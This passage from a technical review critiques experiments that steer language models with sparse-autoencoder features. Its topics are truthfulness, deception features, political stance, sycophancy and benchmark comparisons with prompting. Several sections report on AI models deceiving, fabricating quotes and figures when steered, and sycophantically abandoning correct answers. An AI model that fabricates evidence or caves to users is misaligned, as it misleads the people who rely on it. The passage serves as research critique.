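Neither feature makes the model's answers more accurate. The "unknown" feature pushes the model to decline to answer whether or not it knows the fact, so applying it at a constant strength blocks correct answers along with false ones. The "known" feature cannot supply Wilson Brown's date of birth, because no such date exists.

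The model's internal workings support this reading. When Gemma answers a question about a player, some of its attention heads copy facts from the name to the end of the prompt, where the model writes its answer. Ferrando and colleagues found that the "unknown" feature reduces the attention those heads pay to the name. Strengthening the feature therefore interferes with retrieving a stored fact, but does not check whether the fact is right. The feature also concerns the name as a whole rather than each fact about the player, and a model can recognise a famous player and recall some facts about him correctly while inventing others.

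Ferrando and colleagues steered with coefficients of 400 to 550, which made the added vector about twice as long as the residual stream vector it was added to. They chose the coefficient on separate validation data and ran ten random features at the same layer and strength for comparison. Few of the other studies of truthfulness included such a comparison, though adding a vector that large could easily change a model's behaviour whatever its direction.

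These features may be more useful for monitoring a model than for steering it. A system could decline to answer only when the "unknown" feature is active on a name, which would keep the true answers that constant steering loses. Ferrando and colleagues also report features that seem to represent uncertainty and predict wrong answers, which could be used in the same way.

### Right answers and valid answers

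Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025), in *CorrSteer*, do without opposed texts altogether. Their method has the model answer several thousand questions, marks each answer as right (y = 1) or wrong (y = 0), and calculates how closely the activation of each feature during the answer, zᵢ, goes along with being right:

$$r_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z_i, y)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z_i)\,\mathrm{Var}(y)}}$$

The main version of CorrSteer takes the feature with the highest correlation in each layer and adds its decoder direction while the model answers new questions. The steering coefficient is the feature's average activation on correct answers, so nobody has to set it by hand.

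The idea is attractive for truthfulness because the aim is to find features that accompany true answers rather than talk about truth. But an answer can be marked wrong either because the model doesn't know the answer or because it replies in the wrong format. On MMLU, the model has to reply to each question with A, B, C or D. Gemma 2 2B often writes something else, which Cho and colleagues mark as wrong even if the model would have picked the right letter. A feature that makes the model stick to the four letters will therefore correlate with correct answers, whatever the model knows about medicine or law.

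Forcing the model to choose one of the listed letters removes this problem without any steering. The scores below are percentages from a single run on Gemma. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the test with up to ten options per question.

| Test | Unsteered | Letters forced | Steered | Steered, letters forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 52.2 | 55.4 | 56.3 | not given |
| MMLU-Pro | 14.0 | 30.3 | 17.6 | 31.0 |

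On MMLU, steering added 4.1 points, but forcing the letters alone would have added 3.2. Cho and colleagues cite the remaining 0.9 as evidence that steering does more than correct the format, but this run was better than average. Over five runs, the steered model averaged 55.5%, practically the same as the 55.4% from forcing the letters, and individual runs typically differed from the steered average by about 0.6 points.

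The pattern on MMLU-Pro is even clearer. Forcing the letters more than doubled the unsteered score, so format errors had kept the score well below what the model could achieve. With the letters forced, steering added 0.7 points in this run and about 0.5 on average over five runs. That half-point gain may be real, but CorrSteer improves scores on these tests mostly by getting the model to give a valid answer.

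Cho and colleagues also tested whether the gain came from format by removing every selected feature whose label concerned punctuation, code or other structure. This left features for subjects such as medicine, mathematics and chemistry in 14 of the 25 layers. Steering with these alone gave 55.1% on MMLU, or 89% of the gain from the full set. They take this as evidence against the format explanation, but 55.1% is no better than the score from forcing the model to answer with a letter. A feature that responds to medical text may also make a model more likely to write a letter in an exam. Counting the valid answers before and after steering would have settled the question.

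SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, is a better test of knowledge because the model has to write the answer itself. CorrSteer had no effect there, with Gemma scoring 3.8% without steering and 3.7% with it, and Llama 3.1 8B scoring 0.4% both times. Neither CAA nor two other ways of choosing SAE features did better on Gemma. Cho and colleagues conclude that steering strengthens what a model already does but does not add knowledge. With scores this low, the models had evidently never learned most of the answers, so SimpleQA could hardly have shown a different result. A fairer test would use questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time.

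Steering also made about 180 correct MMLU answers wrong per run, out of about 880 that changed between right and wrong. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems, accuracy fell from 54% to 40% and varied greatly between runs.

Cho and colleagues included two controls. When they replaced the selected features with random ones, accuracy on MMLU fell to 6%, or 29% when the model was forced to answer with a letter, where guessing would give 25%. Shuffling the labels that marked answers right or wrong before choosing features gave almost identical figures. These results show that not just any features would have improved the score. But both controls damaged the model so badly that they don't show how random features would affect accuracy if they disturbed the output only as much as CorrSteer did.

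### Features labelled deception

If a model has a feature for deception, weakening it might make the model tell the truth more often. Whether this is plausible depends on the definition of deception. *Cyclic Ablation* (2025), for example, looks for deception in DistilGPT-2, a model with 82 million parameters, and defines it as deliberately giving a false answer when the prompt calls for one. Its SAEs were trained on 1,000 truthful and 1,000 deceptive statements written by GPT-4. A model that is deceptive in this sense is following an instruction. Removing the features involved would show whether it can still produce a falsehood on demand, not whether it tells the truth when nobody asks it to lie.

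Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, studied whether models claim to be conscious. They steered a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, using Goodfire SAE features whose labels include "acts of deception and dishonesty", "tactical deception and misdirection methods" and one for the assistant playing a character. They prompted the model to focus on its own focusing, then asked whether it was subjectively conscious and told it to answer honestly.

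They steered six of these features one at a time, over a range from −0.6 to +0.6, with ten runs at each setting. Weakening any of them made the model say yes nearly every time when asked if it was conscious, and strengthening them made that answer much rarer. The effect is large and consistent, but it can't show that weakening the features makes the model more truthful, because nobody knows the true answer. Llama might deny being conscious because its training taught it to, and a feature active during that kind of scripted reply could be labelled "roleplay" without having much to do with lying.

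Berg and colleagues therefore applied the same interventions to TruthfulQA, whose questions have accepted answers. But the benchmark measures truthfulness rather than honesty, so it is a poor test of deception. Strengthening a roleplay feature might also make the model answer as a character who believes a misconception, which would lower its score for a reason unrelated to deception.

A test of this kind needs to compare the unsteered model with both steered versions. Suppose the model scores 60% with its deception features weakened and 40% with them strengthened. If it also scores 60% without steering, then weakening the features did not improve its score, and the 20-point difference comes entirely from strengthening them.

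Berg and colleagues also steered with several features at once, drawn at random from their deception and roleplay set. This tests whether the effect depends on one particular feature, but it is not a random-feature control, which would use features unrelated to deception.

Their model has 70 billion parameters, by far the most in any of these experiments. The results on declining to answer, on multiple choice and on the truth of written answers all come from models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Larger models store more facts, so steering may have more to bring out, but they also make fewer errors for it to correct. An effect found in Gemma 2 2B may therefore not hold for a frontier model.

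*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) shows why both the steering strength and the control matter. Its deception directions come from the model's activations on prompts or responses rather than from labelled SAE features. Some come from cases where the model deceived under instruction, and others from cases where it deceived without being told to. An LLM judge rated how much the steered model made things up when it had not been told to deceive. The average fabrication rating without steering was 6.2.

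| Direction subtracted | Coefficient −0.5 | Coefficient −1 | Coefficient −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception, from the prompt | 1.0 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Instructed deception, from the response | 1.1 | 2.0 | 10.9 |
| Spontaneous deception, from the prompt | 1.4 | 3.6 | 9.1 |
| Spontaneous deception, from the response | 2.3 | 20.4 | 35.8 |
| Six random directions, lowest to highest | 4.5–7.0 | 4.1–10.5 | 3.1–11.8 |

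At −0.5, all four directions reduced fabrication more than any random direction did. At −1.5, none did, and subtracting the direction for spontaneous deception taken from responses made the model fabricate far more than it had without steering. Its average coherence rating also fell from 100 to 80. A researcher who tried only the strongest setting would have concluded that removing deception makes a model less truthful, although the weakest setting suggests the opposite.

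## Steering stance on social and political questions

Steering has changed a model's stance only if the model takes a different position on the same target while the topic, tone and facts of its answer stay the same. Suppose someone asks whether the council should ban cars from the city centre, and the unsteered model answers, "Yes. A ban would cut pollution, though some shops could lose trade." A steered model might answer in any of these ways:

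| Steered answer | What changed |
|---|---|
| "No. A ban would cut pollution, but some shops could lose trade." | The stance |
| "Electric buses have become much cheaper to run." | The subject |
| "Yes! Just imagine the clean air, even if a few shops lose trade." | The mood |
| "There are good arguments on both sides, and I'd rather not choose." | The model declines to take a position |

A poorly designed test could count any of these as a success. A judge who asks whether a text sounds left- or right-leaning may accept a change of subject, as seems to have happened with SAE-SSV's continuation about an Arizona politician. A sentiment classifier would probably rate the enthusiastic answer as more favourable to the ban. A multiple-choice test with only "yes" and "no" as options cannot record an answer that declines to choose.

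The facts are the hardest to hold constant, because anyone arguing the other side will normally pick different ones. It seems fair to let the steered model choose different facts but not invent any.

The test should also include a reversed question, such as "Should the council keep the centre open to cars?" If steering merely makes the model say "yes" more often, the model would appear to support the ban under one wording and oppose it under the other. Questions about other policies would show whether the steering changed only the model's view of the car ban or its politics in general.

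### Anthropic's test on Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) is the earliest detailed test of this kind. It covers 29 features from the largest of Templeton and colleagues' SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers looked for features related to social bias and political ideology without using contrastive identification. The list in Durmus (2024), *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”*, includes features for ageism, opposition to abortion, left-wing politics and political neutrality, and a few less obvious ones, such as Asian food.

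An automated method labeled each feature by describing the texts on which the feature is active, so "gender bias awareness" describes the subject of those texts, not the effect of strengthening the feature.

The researchers steered each feature at nine strengths from −20 to 20. They measured general ability with MMLU and with PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research. For all 29 features, MMLU accuracy held up fairly well at strengths between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. PubMedQA accuracy followed a similar pattern.

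In one example, the researchers asked the model to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, it offered several endings, some with "she" and one with "he". With the gender bias feature at strength 5, it wrote "she answered politely" and added a comment about nursing being a mostly female profession. At strength 12, it rambled about women in elementary teaching instead of the nurse.

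For social bias, the researchers used BBQ, a question-answering benchmark that covers nine kinds of bias, and kept the steering strength between −5 and 5. Strengthening the gender bias feature across that range raised the gender bias score by 10%. It also raised the age bias score by 13%, although the feature has no evident connection with age. Anthropic calls such changes off-target effects.

Two other features lowered the bias scores in all nine categories. Setting "multiple perspectives and balance" to 5 lowered the age bias score by 17%, the disability score by 7% and the overall score by about 3%, compared with no steering, while accuracy on BBQ held steady. "Neutrality and impartiality" also reduced bias but slightly lowered accuracy. The correct choice on many BBQ questions is "unknown" because they don't contain enough information to answer. A feature that made the model choose "unknown"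 more often would improve accuracy on those questions and reduce it on the ones that have an answer, which may be what happened with the neutrality feature.

The test that came closest to measuring stance used multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration. This table shows how the share of anti-abortion and anti-immigration answers changed as steering increased within the range of −5 to 5. The figures are evidently percentage points, because Anthropic describes a fall from 25% to near zero as a decrease of 25%.

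| Feature | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition to abortion | +50 | +21.6 |
| Left-wing politics | −47 | −25 |
| Political neutrality | +18 | +24 |
| Awareness of discrimination | not given | −25 |
| Immigrants taking jobs | not given | +3.9 |

These are large effects from single features, and the questions kept the target fixed, so the model's choices did move from one position to another. General damage to the model cannot explain the result for the left-wing politics feature. A model that picked at random between two options would give anti-immigration answers half the time, but this feature reduced them from 25% to near zero.

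The effect of the political neutrality feature is harder to interpret. It raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, which Anthropic takes as a sign of neutrality. But a model that answered at random would also score 50%, and so would one that always chose the first option if the positions of the answers varied.

The immigration results suggest that these features do not each control a single issue. The feature for opposition to abortion moved answers about immigration more than five times as far as the feature for immigrants taking jobs. The jobs feature may have had so little effect on the model's position because texts about immigrants taking jobs include rebuttals as well as complaints. The abortion feature may partly represent a conservative speaker. In American politics, people who oppose abortion are more likely to favour limits on immigration, and a model could easily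 have learned this from its training text.

Prompts had similar side effects. The researchers told the unsteered model to hold one of five views on abortion and then asked it about both subjects:

| View on abortion in the prompt | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly for abortion rights | 13.1% | 40.9% |
| Generally for abortion rights | 12.8% | 16.3% |
| Mixed feelings | 46.5% | 34.2% |
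| Generally against abortion | 83.0% | 51.5% |
| Strongly against abortion | 68.1% | 48.5% |

Prompting the model to oppose abortion also made its answers more anti-immigration, so at least part of the off-target effect seems to come from associations the model has learned and not from a flaw in the SAE. But association does not explain everything, because the prompt strongly in favour of abortion rights produced far more anti-immigration answers than the milder one.

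Most of the changes Anthropic reported are measured between steering strengths of −5 and 5, so they do not show whether strengthening and weakening a feature work equally well. The researchers sampled only ten answers to each question, which made the scores noisy. They steered the model both while it read the question and while it answered, so a feature could have changed how the model understood the question. Since the model only had to choose an option, the results do not show how steering would affect the tone or factual accuracy of a written answer.

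### Features from the tweets of politicians

Few other experiments have used SAE features to steer political positions, and stance has the least evidence of the three attributes. SAE-SSV moved texts only from left to right, and Zhang and colleagues' pilot on individualism gives excerpts from two features. Some related work steers without SAEs. For instance, *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports shifting models' ideology in several languages by changing attention head outputs. Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) found that Gemma 2 9B was easier to steer politically than Llama 3.1 8B, and used SAEs to measure how rich each model's political features were.

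Tam (2026) did steer with SAE features in *The Neutral Mask*. She trained an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B's activations for 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress, then trained a linear classifier to predict each author's party from the features. This is a form of contrastive identification, but the tweets are not in matched pairs, and politicians from the two parties write about different subjects in different styles. One feature that pointed towards a Republican author responded to numbered lists and formal citations, because Republicans had used that format more often in the tweets that activated it most.

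Tam found five features with recognisable political content among those the classifier relied on most. She steered with two of them, one for attacks on President Biden and one for progressive advocacy, and with three style features. The coefficients ranged from −6 to 6, and the 12 prompts covered politics, science and everyday matters. She tested both the base model and the Instruct version, which Meta trained further to follow instructions.

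Tam reports that the base model's political text followed the steering, while the Instruct model stayed balanced throughout. Her printed examples support the first claim less well than they seem to, because only one of the three political examples shows a change of position. Without steering, the base model described federal diversity programmes as a good idea. With the anti-Biden feature at 6, it called them "a joke". With the progressive feature at 6, it called them a moral imperative, but it had already been in favour. On abortion, it wrote that access should be "a right, not a privilege" both with and without the progressive feature.

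Tam prints steered text only for a coefficient of 6 and does not count how many outputs changed position. Her table of "partisan score shifts" covers every coefficient, but each figure is just the coefficient multiplied by the overlap between the steered direction and the direction that separates the parties, so it does not depend on what the model wrote. She also includes no random directions for comparison.

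The Instruct model's resistance is interesting because most people use models of that kind. Tam concludes that the later training cut the connection between the model's political features and its output. Alternatively, steering these two features at these strengths may not have been enough to change its position. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) reports that the same Instruct model did change position when she pushed its activations along the whole direction that best separated Republican from Democratic tweets, by 15% to 30% of the activation vector's length.

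That experiment used no SAE features for steering, but its outputs show how the parts of an answer can change separately:

- Asked to complete "Medicare for All would", the model promised comprehensive insurance when steered left. When steered right it predicted "a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed this to a real Republican congressman, with an invented figure for the tax increase. The position changed, but so did the facts.
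- On repealing Obamacare, both versions were against it. The left-steered text quoted a Democratic senator and the right-steered text cited medical associations, so only the sources changed.
- On adding seats to the Supreme Court, the left-steered text opposed the idea and the right-steered text argued that it would be constitutional. If anything, the two sides were the wrong way round.
- Asked where to move in the United States, the model suggested Austin and Portland when steered left, and Oklahoma City and Omaha when steered right. There was no policy to take a position on.

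Tam tried 150 prompts but again doesn't report how often each pattern occurred. The invented quotations matter most for anyone who wants to steer stance, because a model that makes up evidence for its new position has also become less truthful. A fair comparison with SAE features would check for invented evidence, which Anthropic's multiple-choice test could not detect.

### Agreeing with the user

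A sycophantic model can appear to change its stance because it adopts the user's view. The difference shows only when users hold opposing views. In this made-up example, the figures are the share of answers that support the car ban:

| | User supports the ban | User opposes the ban |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 70% | 40% |
| Stance feature strengthened | 90% | 60% |
| Agreement feature strengthened | 90% | 20% |

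The stance feature increases the model's support for the ban regardless of the user's view, while the agreement feature moves the model towards each user's view and has an average effect of zero on support for the ban. A researcher who tested only users in favour of the ban would see support rise from 70% to 90% with either feature and could not tell them apart.

Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *No Matter Who You Are*, studied agreement of this kind through "addressivity", the literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin's term for how an utterance is directed at someone. They hypothesized that training a model to satisfy the person it addresses makes it sycophantic. To find the relevant features, they compared responses to the same content with and without a cue that someone was speaking to the model. The cue was the model's own chat format, an instruction to reply to a user, or the first person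 ("I think the answer is B" instead of "My friend thinks the answer is B").

For each cue, they selected the feature whose average activation rose most and the feature whose average activation fell most. New texts with different cues produced the same features. To steer in two directions, they added one feature or the other, whereas Zhang and colleagues reversed the sign of a single feature.

The test closest to stance is a debate. Sun and colleagues assign the model a position on a controversial question, and the user keeps disagreeing. The score is the number of turns before the model first abandons its position. Without steering, Gemma 2 9B Instruct lasted 3.18 turns and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct lasted 2.77. They also steered with random features at the same layer and coefficient. The table shows the change in turns relative to the unsteered model in the same test.

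| Feature added | Gemma, chosen | Gemma, random | Llama, chosen | Llama, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More addressed, instruction | −0.79 | +0.04 | −0.60 | −0.47 |
| More addressed, first person | −0.56 | +0.10 | −0.14 | −1.13 |
| More addressed, chat format | −0.38 | −0.29 | −0.14 | −1.13 |
| Less addressed, instruction | +0.58 | +0.03 | +0.69 | −0.48 |
| Less addressed, first person | +0.77 | +0.10 | +0.72 | −0.47 |
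| Less addressed, chat format | +0.55 | −0.16 | +1.09 | −0.22 |

(On Llama, the first-person and chat-format cues led to the same "more addressed" feature, so those two rows repeat one result.)

The "less addressed" features made both models hold their positions longer and random features did not, which is good evidence that an SAE feature can make a model less likely to give in. The evidence that a feature can make a model more likely to give in is weaker. Sun and colleagues write that random features had no such effect, but on Llama they also made the model give in sooner, in one case by far more than the chosen feature did. The unsteered Llama also lasted 3.35 turns in the random-feature test, 0.58 more than in the main test, and many of the effects in the table are about that size.

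Even the clear results concern how persistently the model defends a position, not which position it takes. The researchers assign the position, so a "less addressed" feature should make the model keep defending it whether it supports or opposes a policy.

On factual questions, the results depend on how the user disagrees. In one test, Gemma answers a multiple-choice question and the user replies, "I don't think that's right." Without steering, Gemma abandoned 75% of its correct answers. The strongest "more addressed" feature raised this rate to 85%, but also cut Gemma's accuracy before the user objected from 71.5% to 66.6%. The "less addressed" features lowered the abandonment rate to about 73%, which is within the 72% to 77% range that random features produced.

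In another test, the user states a wrong answer as their own belief and asks, "Am I right?" Sun and colleagues used a "more addressed" feature taken from each base model. It made Gemma say "Yes" 36 percentage points more often, but Llama only 0.4 points more often. The test does not show whether Gemma had become more deferential or just more inclined to say "Yes", because "Yes" is always the answer that agrees with the user. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes a check for this problem in another sycophancy experiment. The check repeats a two-option test with the order of the options reversed and also steers along a random direction of equal size.

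Steering had some of its largest effects on tone. Sun and colleagues gave the models posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing posts where human readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They measured how much more often the model validated the poster's feelings than human respondents did. For Gemma, the gap was 50 points without steering, 81 with the strongest "more addressed" feature and 39 with the most effective "less addressed" one, while random features left it between 47 and 52. A reply can sympathise with someone and still tell them they were wrong, so the change in tone need not involve a change in judgement.

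*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) also steers against sycophancy with SAE features, and raises the concern that these features might track politeness or positivity rather than sycophancy. To check this, it compares how strongly the chosen features and random ones correlate with seven characteristics of sycophantic text. But politeness and positive sentiment are among the seven, so a strong correlation with them would add to the concern.

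Findings about sycophancy on facts may also not apply to sycophancy on opinions. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares the directions in several models for accepting a user's false claim, for lying about facts and for agreeing with a user's opinion. The first two overlap considerably, with cosine similarities of 0.43 to 0.81, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap. The direction for agreeing with opinions barely overlaps with the direction for factual correctness, with a similarity below 0.14. Steering a feature could therefore stop a model from accepting wrong quiz answers but leave it just as ready to agree with the user about a car ban.

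## Comparison with prompts and simpler steering vectors

A user can get a favourable restaurant review from a chat model by asking for one. Prompting requires no SAE, labelled texts or access to the model's activations, so it is the obvious baseline for steering. Neither the SAE-SSV experiments nor those of Kaneko and colleagues included a comparison with prompting. Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods for personality, and neither was better on every trait.

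### A benchmark of 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) makes a much broader comparison. It tests steering at two layers in each of two instruction-tuned models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts are labels from Neuronpedia's catalogue of Gemma Scope features, so each has an SAE feature that supposedly represents it. If the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge, the steered model must follow an ordinary instruction and include the bridge in its answer.

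An LLM judge gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for containing the concept (c), for relating to the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

The harmonic mean of the ratings is zero if any rating is zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0, even though their arithmetic mean is 1.33. An answer that never mentions the bridge therefore scores 0, as does one that ignores the instruction and talks only about the bridge.

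For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths on ten instructions. They chose the strength that scored best on five of the instructions and reported its score on the other five. Every method therefore ran at its own best strength, which Zhang and colleagues did not ensure in their comparison with CAA. For the prompt baseline, Wu and colleagues had another language model write a prompt about the concept and placed it before the instruction.

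| Method | Average | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.698 | 0.731 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.701 | 0.722 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.637 | 0.641 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.633 | 0.509 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.297 | 0.178 |
| SAE feature, chosen by label | 0.165 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.177 | 0.151 |
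| SAE feature, chosen by detection | 0.157 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.166 | 0.132 |

LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weights, and LoReFT does so by training an edit to its activations. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single direction both to detect the concept and to make the model more likely to write responses that contain it. Difference in means is the calculation behind CAA. These methods used up to 144 examples per concept. Half were responses that GPT-4o-mini wrote to include the concept, and half were ordinary responses from the model itself.

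An answer with no zero ratings scores at least 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at most one answer in six contained the concept, related to the instruction and was readable. With prompts on the 9B model, at least half of the answers met all three criteria.

On the 2B model, prompting was no better than LoReFT and only slightly better than ReFT-r1 at layer 10. It was well ahead of both on the 9B model, probably because the larger model follows instructions better. If so, prompts would be even harder to beat on the far larger models that most people use.

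Difference in means beat the SAE feature on about 59% of concepts, counting ties as half. But their average scores differ by only 0.07, and both are more than 0.6 below the prompt's. The benchmark is therefore mainly evidence against steering with simple fixed vectors, and only secondarily against SAEs.

It also bears on whether a vector trained without an SAE could do as well, a question SAE-SSV left open. ReFT-r1 uses no SAE and scored more than three times as high as the SAE features. However, a simpler vector that Wu and colleagues trained only to make the example responses more likely scored 0.026. Training a vector without an SAE can work well, but the result depends a good deal on how one trains and scales the vector.

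### Detecting a concept and producing it

Wu and colleagues attribute the poor SAE scores partly to the labels. Neuronpedia's automated labels often describe individual words and miss more abstract meanings. A feature with the wrong label will steer towards something other than the concept the judge is looking for.

To give SAEs a better chance, Wu and colleagues also used the 144 examples to choose a feature for each concept. They recorded every feature's highest activation on each example and picked the feature that best separated examples with the concept from those without it. This raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but made steering slightly worse.

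The procedure is close to contrastive identification with one feature per concept, except that it contrasts each concept with neutral text instead of an opposite. It brought no benefit across hundreds of concepts. Zhang and colleagues also read the steered text before accepting a feature, which could make the difference.

Arad and colleagues replace that reading with an automatic score. They first find the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder direction promotes most, by applying to it the matrix that the model uses to turn its last activation into token predictions. The input score then measures whether the feature also responds to those tokens. They take 20 to 100 sentences that activate the feature, find the token with the highest activation in each, and compute the share of these tokens that are among the 20.

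For the output score, they give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and strongly amplify the feature. Among the 20 tokens, they take the one that the model now ranks highest as the next token. If it has probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens, then

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p \qquad S_{\mathrm{out}} = P_{\mathrm{steered}} - P_{\mathrm{unsteered}}$$

If the best-ranked of a feature's tokens has a probability of 0.0001 without steering, and amplifying the feature makes one of them, "hair", the most likely next token with a probability of 0.8, the output score is about 0.8. The rank hardly matters, because at least r tokens have a probability of p or more, so r × p cannot exceed 1 and the factor in brackets lowers P by at most 1/V. In practice, the score is the probability that the model gives to one of the feature's tokens when the feature is amplified.

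High input scores are common in the first half of the model's layers and high output scores in the last third, while features in the middle tend to score low on both. Some features score high on both, but amplifying them often produces words that usually follow the token most associated with them, instead of the token itself. For example, amplifying a feature for "contact" made the model write "lenses" repeatedly.

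Arad and colleagues first tested the output score by counting how often a feature's 20 tokens appeared in steered text. The count rose from about 0.5 per text to between 1.1 and 1.4 when they kept only features with an output score above 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random had no such effect. But this test is partly circular, because the score already measures whether a feature promotes those tokens. AxBench is a better test, since its judge looks for the concept in the label. Arad and colleagues ran it on the 9B model:

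| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Prompt, as Wu and colleagues reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues describe comes from comparing their filtered features with the earlier published scores. The gain over their own unfiltered run is smaller, at 86% for layer 20 and 21% for layer 31.

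Arad and colleagues suggest that their unfiltered scores were higher because they used different instructions or because LLM judges are unstable. The order of the arithmetic probably contributed too. Wu and colleagues calculate a harmonic mean for each answer and then average the results, while Arad and colleagues average each rating over five answers and then take the harmonic mean. Suppose there are two fluent answers, one that contains the concept but ignores the instruction and one that follows the instruction but leaves out the concept. The first method scores both answers 0. The second averages the ratings to 1 for concept, 1 for instruction and 2 for fluency, which gives a score of 1.2. Averaging first can never give a lower score and will often give a higher one.

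The filtered scores therefore can't support Arad and colleagues' conclusion that SAE features match supervised methods, whose scores they took from the original study. The filter also removes concepts whose features have low output scores from the average, whereas the prompt was scored on all 500 concepts. Still, the gain within their own experiment is good evidence that many AxBench features failed because they have little direct effect on the output.

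### Choosing concepts to suit the features

In *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*, Jørgensen and Hansen relabel the features instead. They use posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, where users tag each post with its topics. For each feature, they measure the share of a post's tokens on which the feature is active, and predict that the post has a certain tag if that share exceeds a threshold. They then label each feature with the tag it predicts best.

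Their measure of a good prediction is a version of the F1 score:

$$F = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}$$

TP is the number of posts for which the feature correctly predicts the tag, FP is the number of false alarms, and FN is the number of tagged posts the feature misses. The weight w adjusts for how common the tag is, and is 1 in the ordinary F1 score. With their settings, w is about 10 for a tag on 1% of posts.

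In a made-up example, 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball". One feature is active on 60 of them and on 20 other posts, while another is active on only 30 of them but on just one other post. The first feature has the higher ordinary F1 score (0.67 versus 0.46), but the second has the higher weighted score (0.43 versus 0.33). The weighting therefore benefits features that are rarely active on other subjects, even if they miss many relevant posts.

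Jørgensen and Hansen dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, then kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs. They used these pairs to steer Gemma 2 9B at layers 17 and 32 and scored the answers as in AxBench. On several forums, the features did about as well as LoRA had in the original study, but they did worse than prompting. The claim in the paper's title therefore holds at most for the weaker baselines.

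The comparison with LoRA is also uneven. Jørgensen and Hansen used different concepts, different layers and much larger SAEs than Wu and colleagues, and did not train LoRA or compute difference-in-means vectors for the new concepts. Their prompt baseline scored clearly higher on the Stack Exchange tags than on Neuronpedia's labels, probably because a topic like baseball is easier to understand and to include. LoRA might also have scored higher on the Stack Exchange tags.

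They also chose the concepts to suit the features, testing only the 50 best matches. Wu and colleagues instead drew concepts at random and needed a feature for each. Steering sentiment is closer to Wu and colleagues' setup, because the attribute is fixed and the SAE may have no good feature for it.

Wu and colleagues state that they chose the steering strength separately for each concept in AxBench. This rules out another explanation for the low SAE scores, Jørgensen and Hansen's suggestion that Wu and colleagues used one strength for all features.

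The experiment does show that better labels help. When the judge rated only whether the concept was present, SAE features came close to prompts, so most of their disadvantage was in fluency and following the instruction. Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference. Researchers can therefore find features that steer towards a topic by carefully contrasting many real posts, without checking the features' output, at least when they are free to choose the topics. The method did not work well on Llama 3.1 8B, which is the same size and family as the model Zhang and colleagues steered.

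### Steering the type of question

The best result against prompting comes from a narrower task. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise (2026) had models ask one question about a controversial topic, such as compulsory voting, and tried to control the type of question through steering. A question about implementation might be how to enforce compulsory voting, while one about alternatives might be how else to raise turnout.

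Morise begins by measuring how often each SAE feature is active on texts of the target type and on a comparison set. If the two rates are p and q, the Jensen–Shannon divergence for that feature is

$$j = H\!\left(\tfrac{p+q}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(q)$$

where H is the entropy of a yes-or-no event, the uncertainty about whether the feature is active. The divergence measures how much one learns about which set a text came from by checking whether the feature is active. It is 0 if the rates are equal and 1 bit if the feature is always active in one set and never in the other.

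Zhang and colleagues' difference in frequency is 10 points both for frequencies of 2% and 12% and for frequencies of 45% and 55%. The divergence is 0.031 bits for the first pair and 0.007 for the second, because activity in a rarely active feature is better evidence of a text's type.

The overall distance between the two sets is the sum of the divergences of all features. Morise builds a steering vector meant to bring the comparison texts as close as possible to the target. The method passes each feature's decoder direction through the SAE's encoder to predict which other features it would make more or less active. It adds the feature that should reduce the distance most, recalculates the weights of all features chosen so far and repeats. A limit excludes features that would push the activity too far from that of ordinary text.

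This method can select a feature that is equally active in both sets if its direction changes other features in the right way. In a separate experiment on making answers safer, six of the ten most influential features responded to phrases not directly connected to safety, such as "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing". But the prediction relies on the SAE at one layer and does not follow the effect through the later layers to the text.

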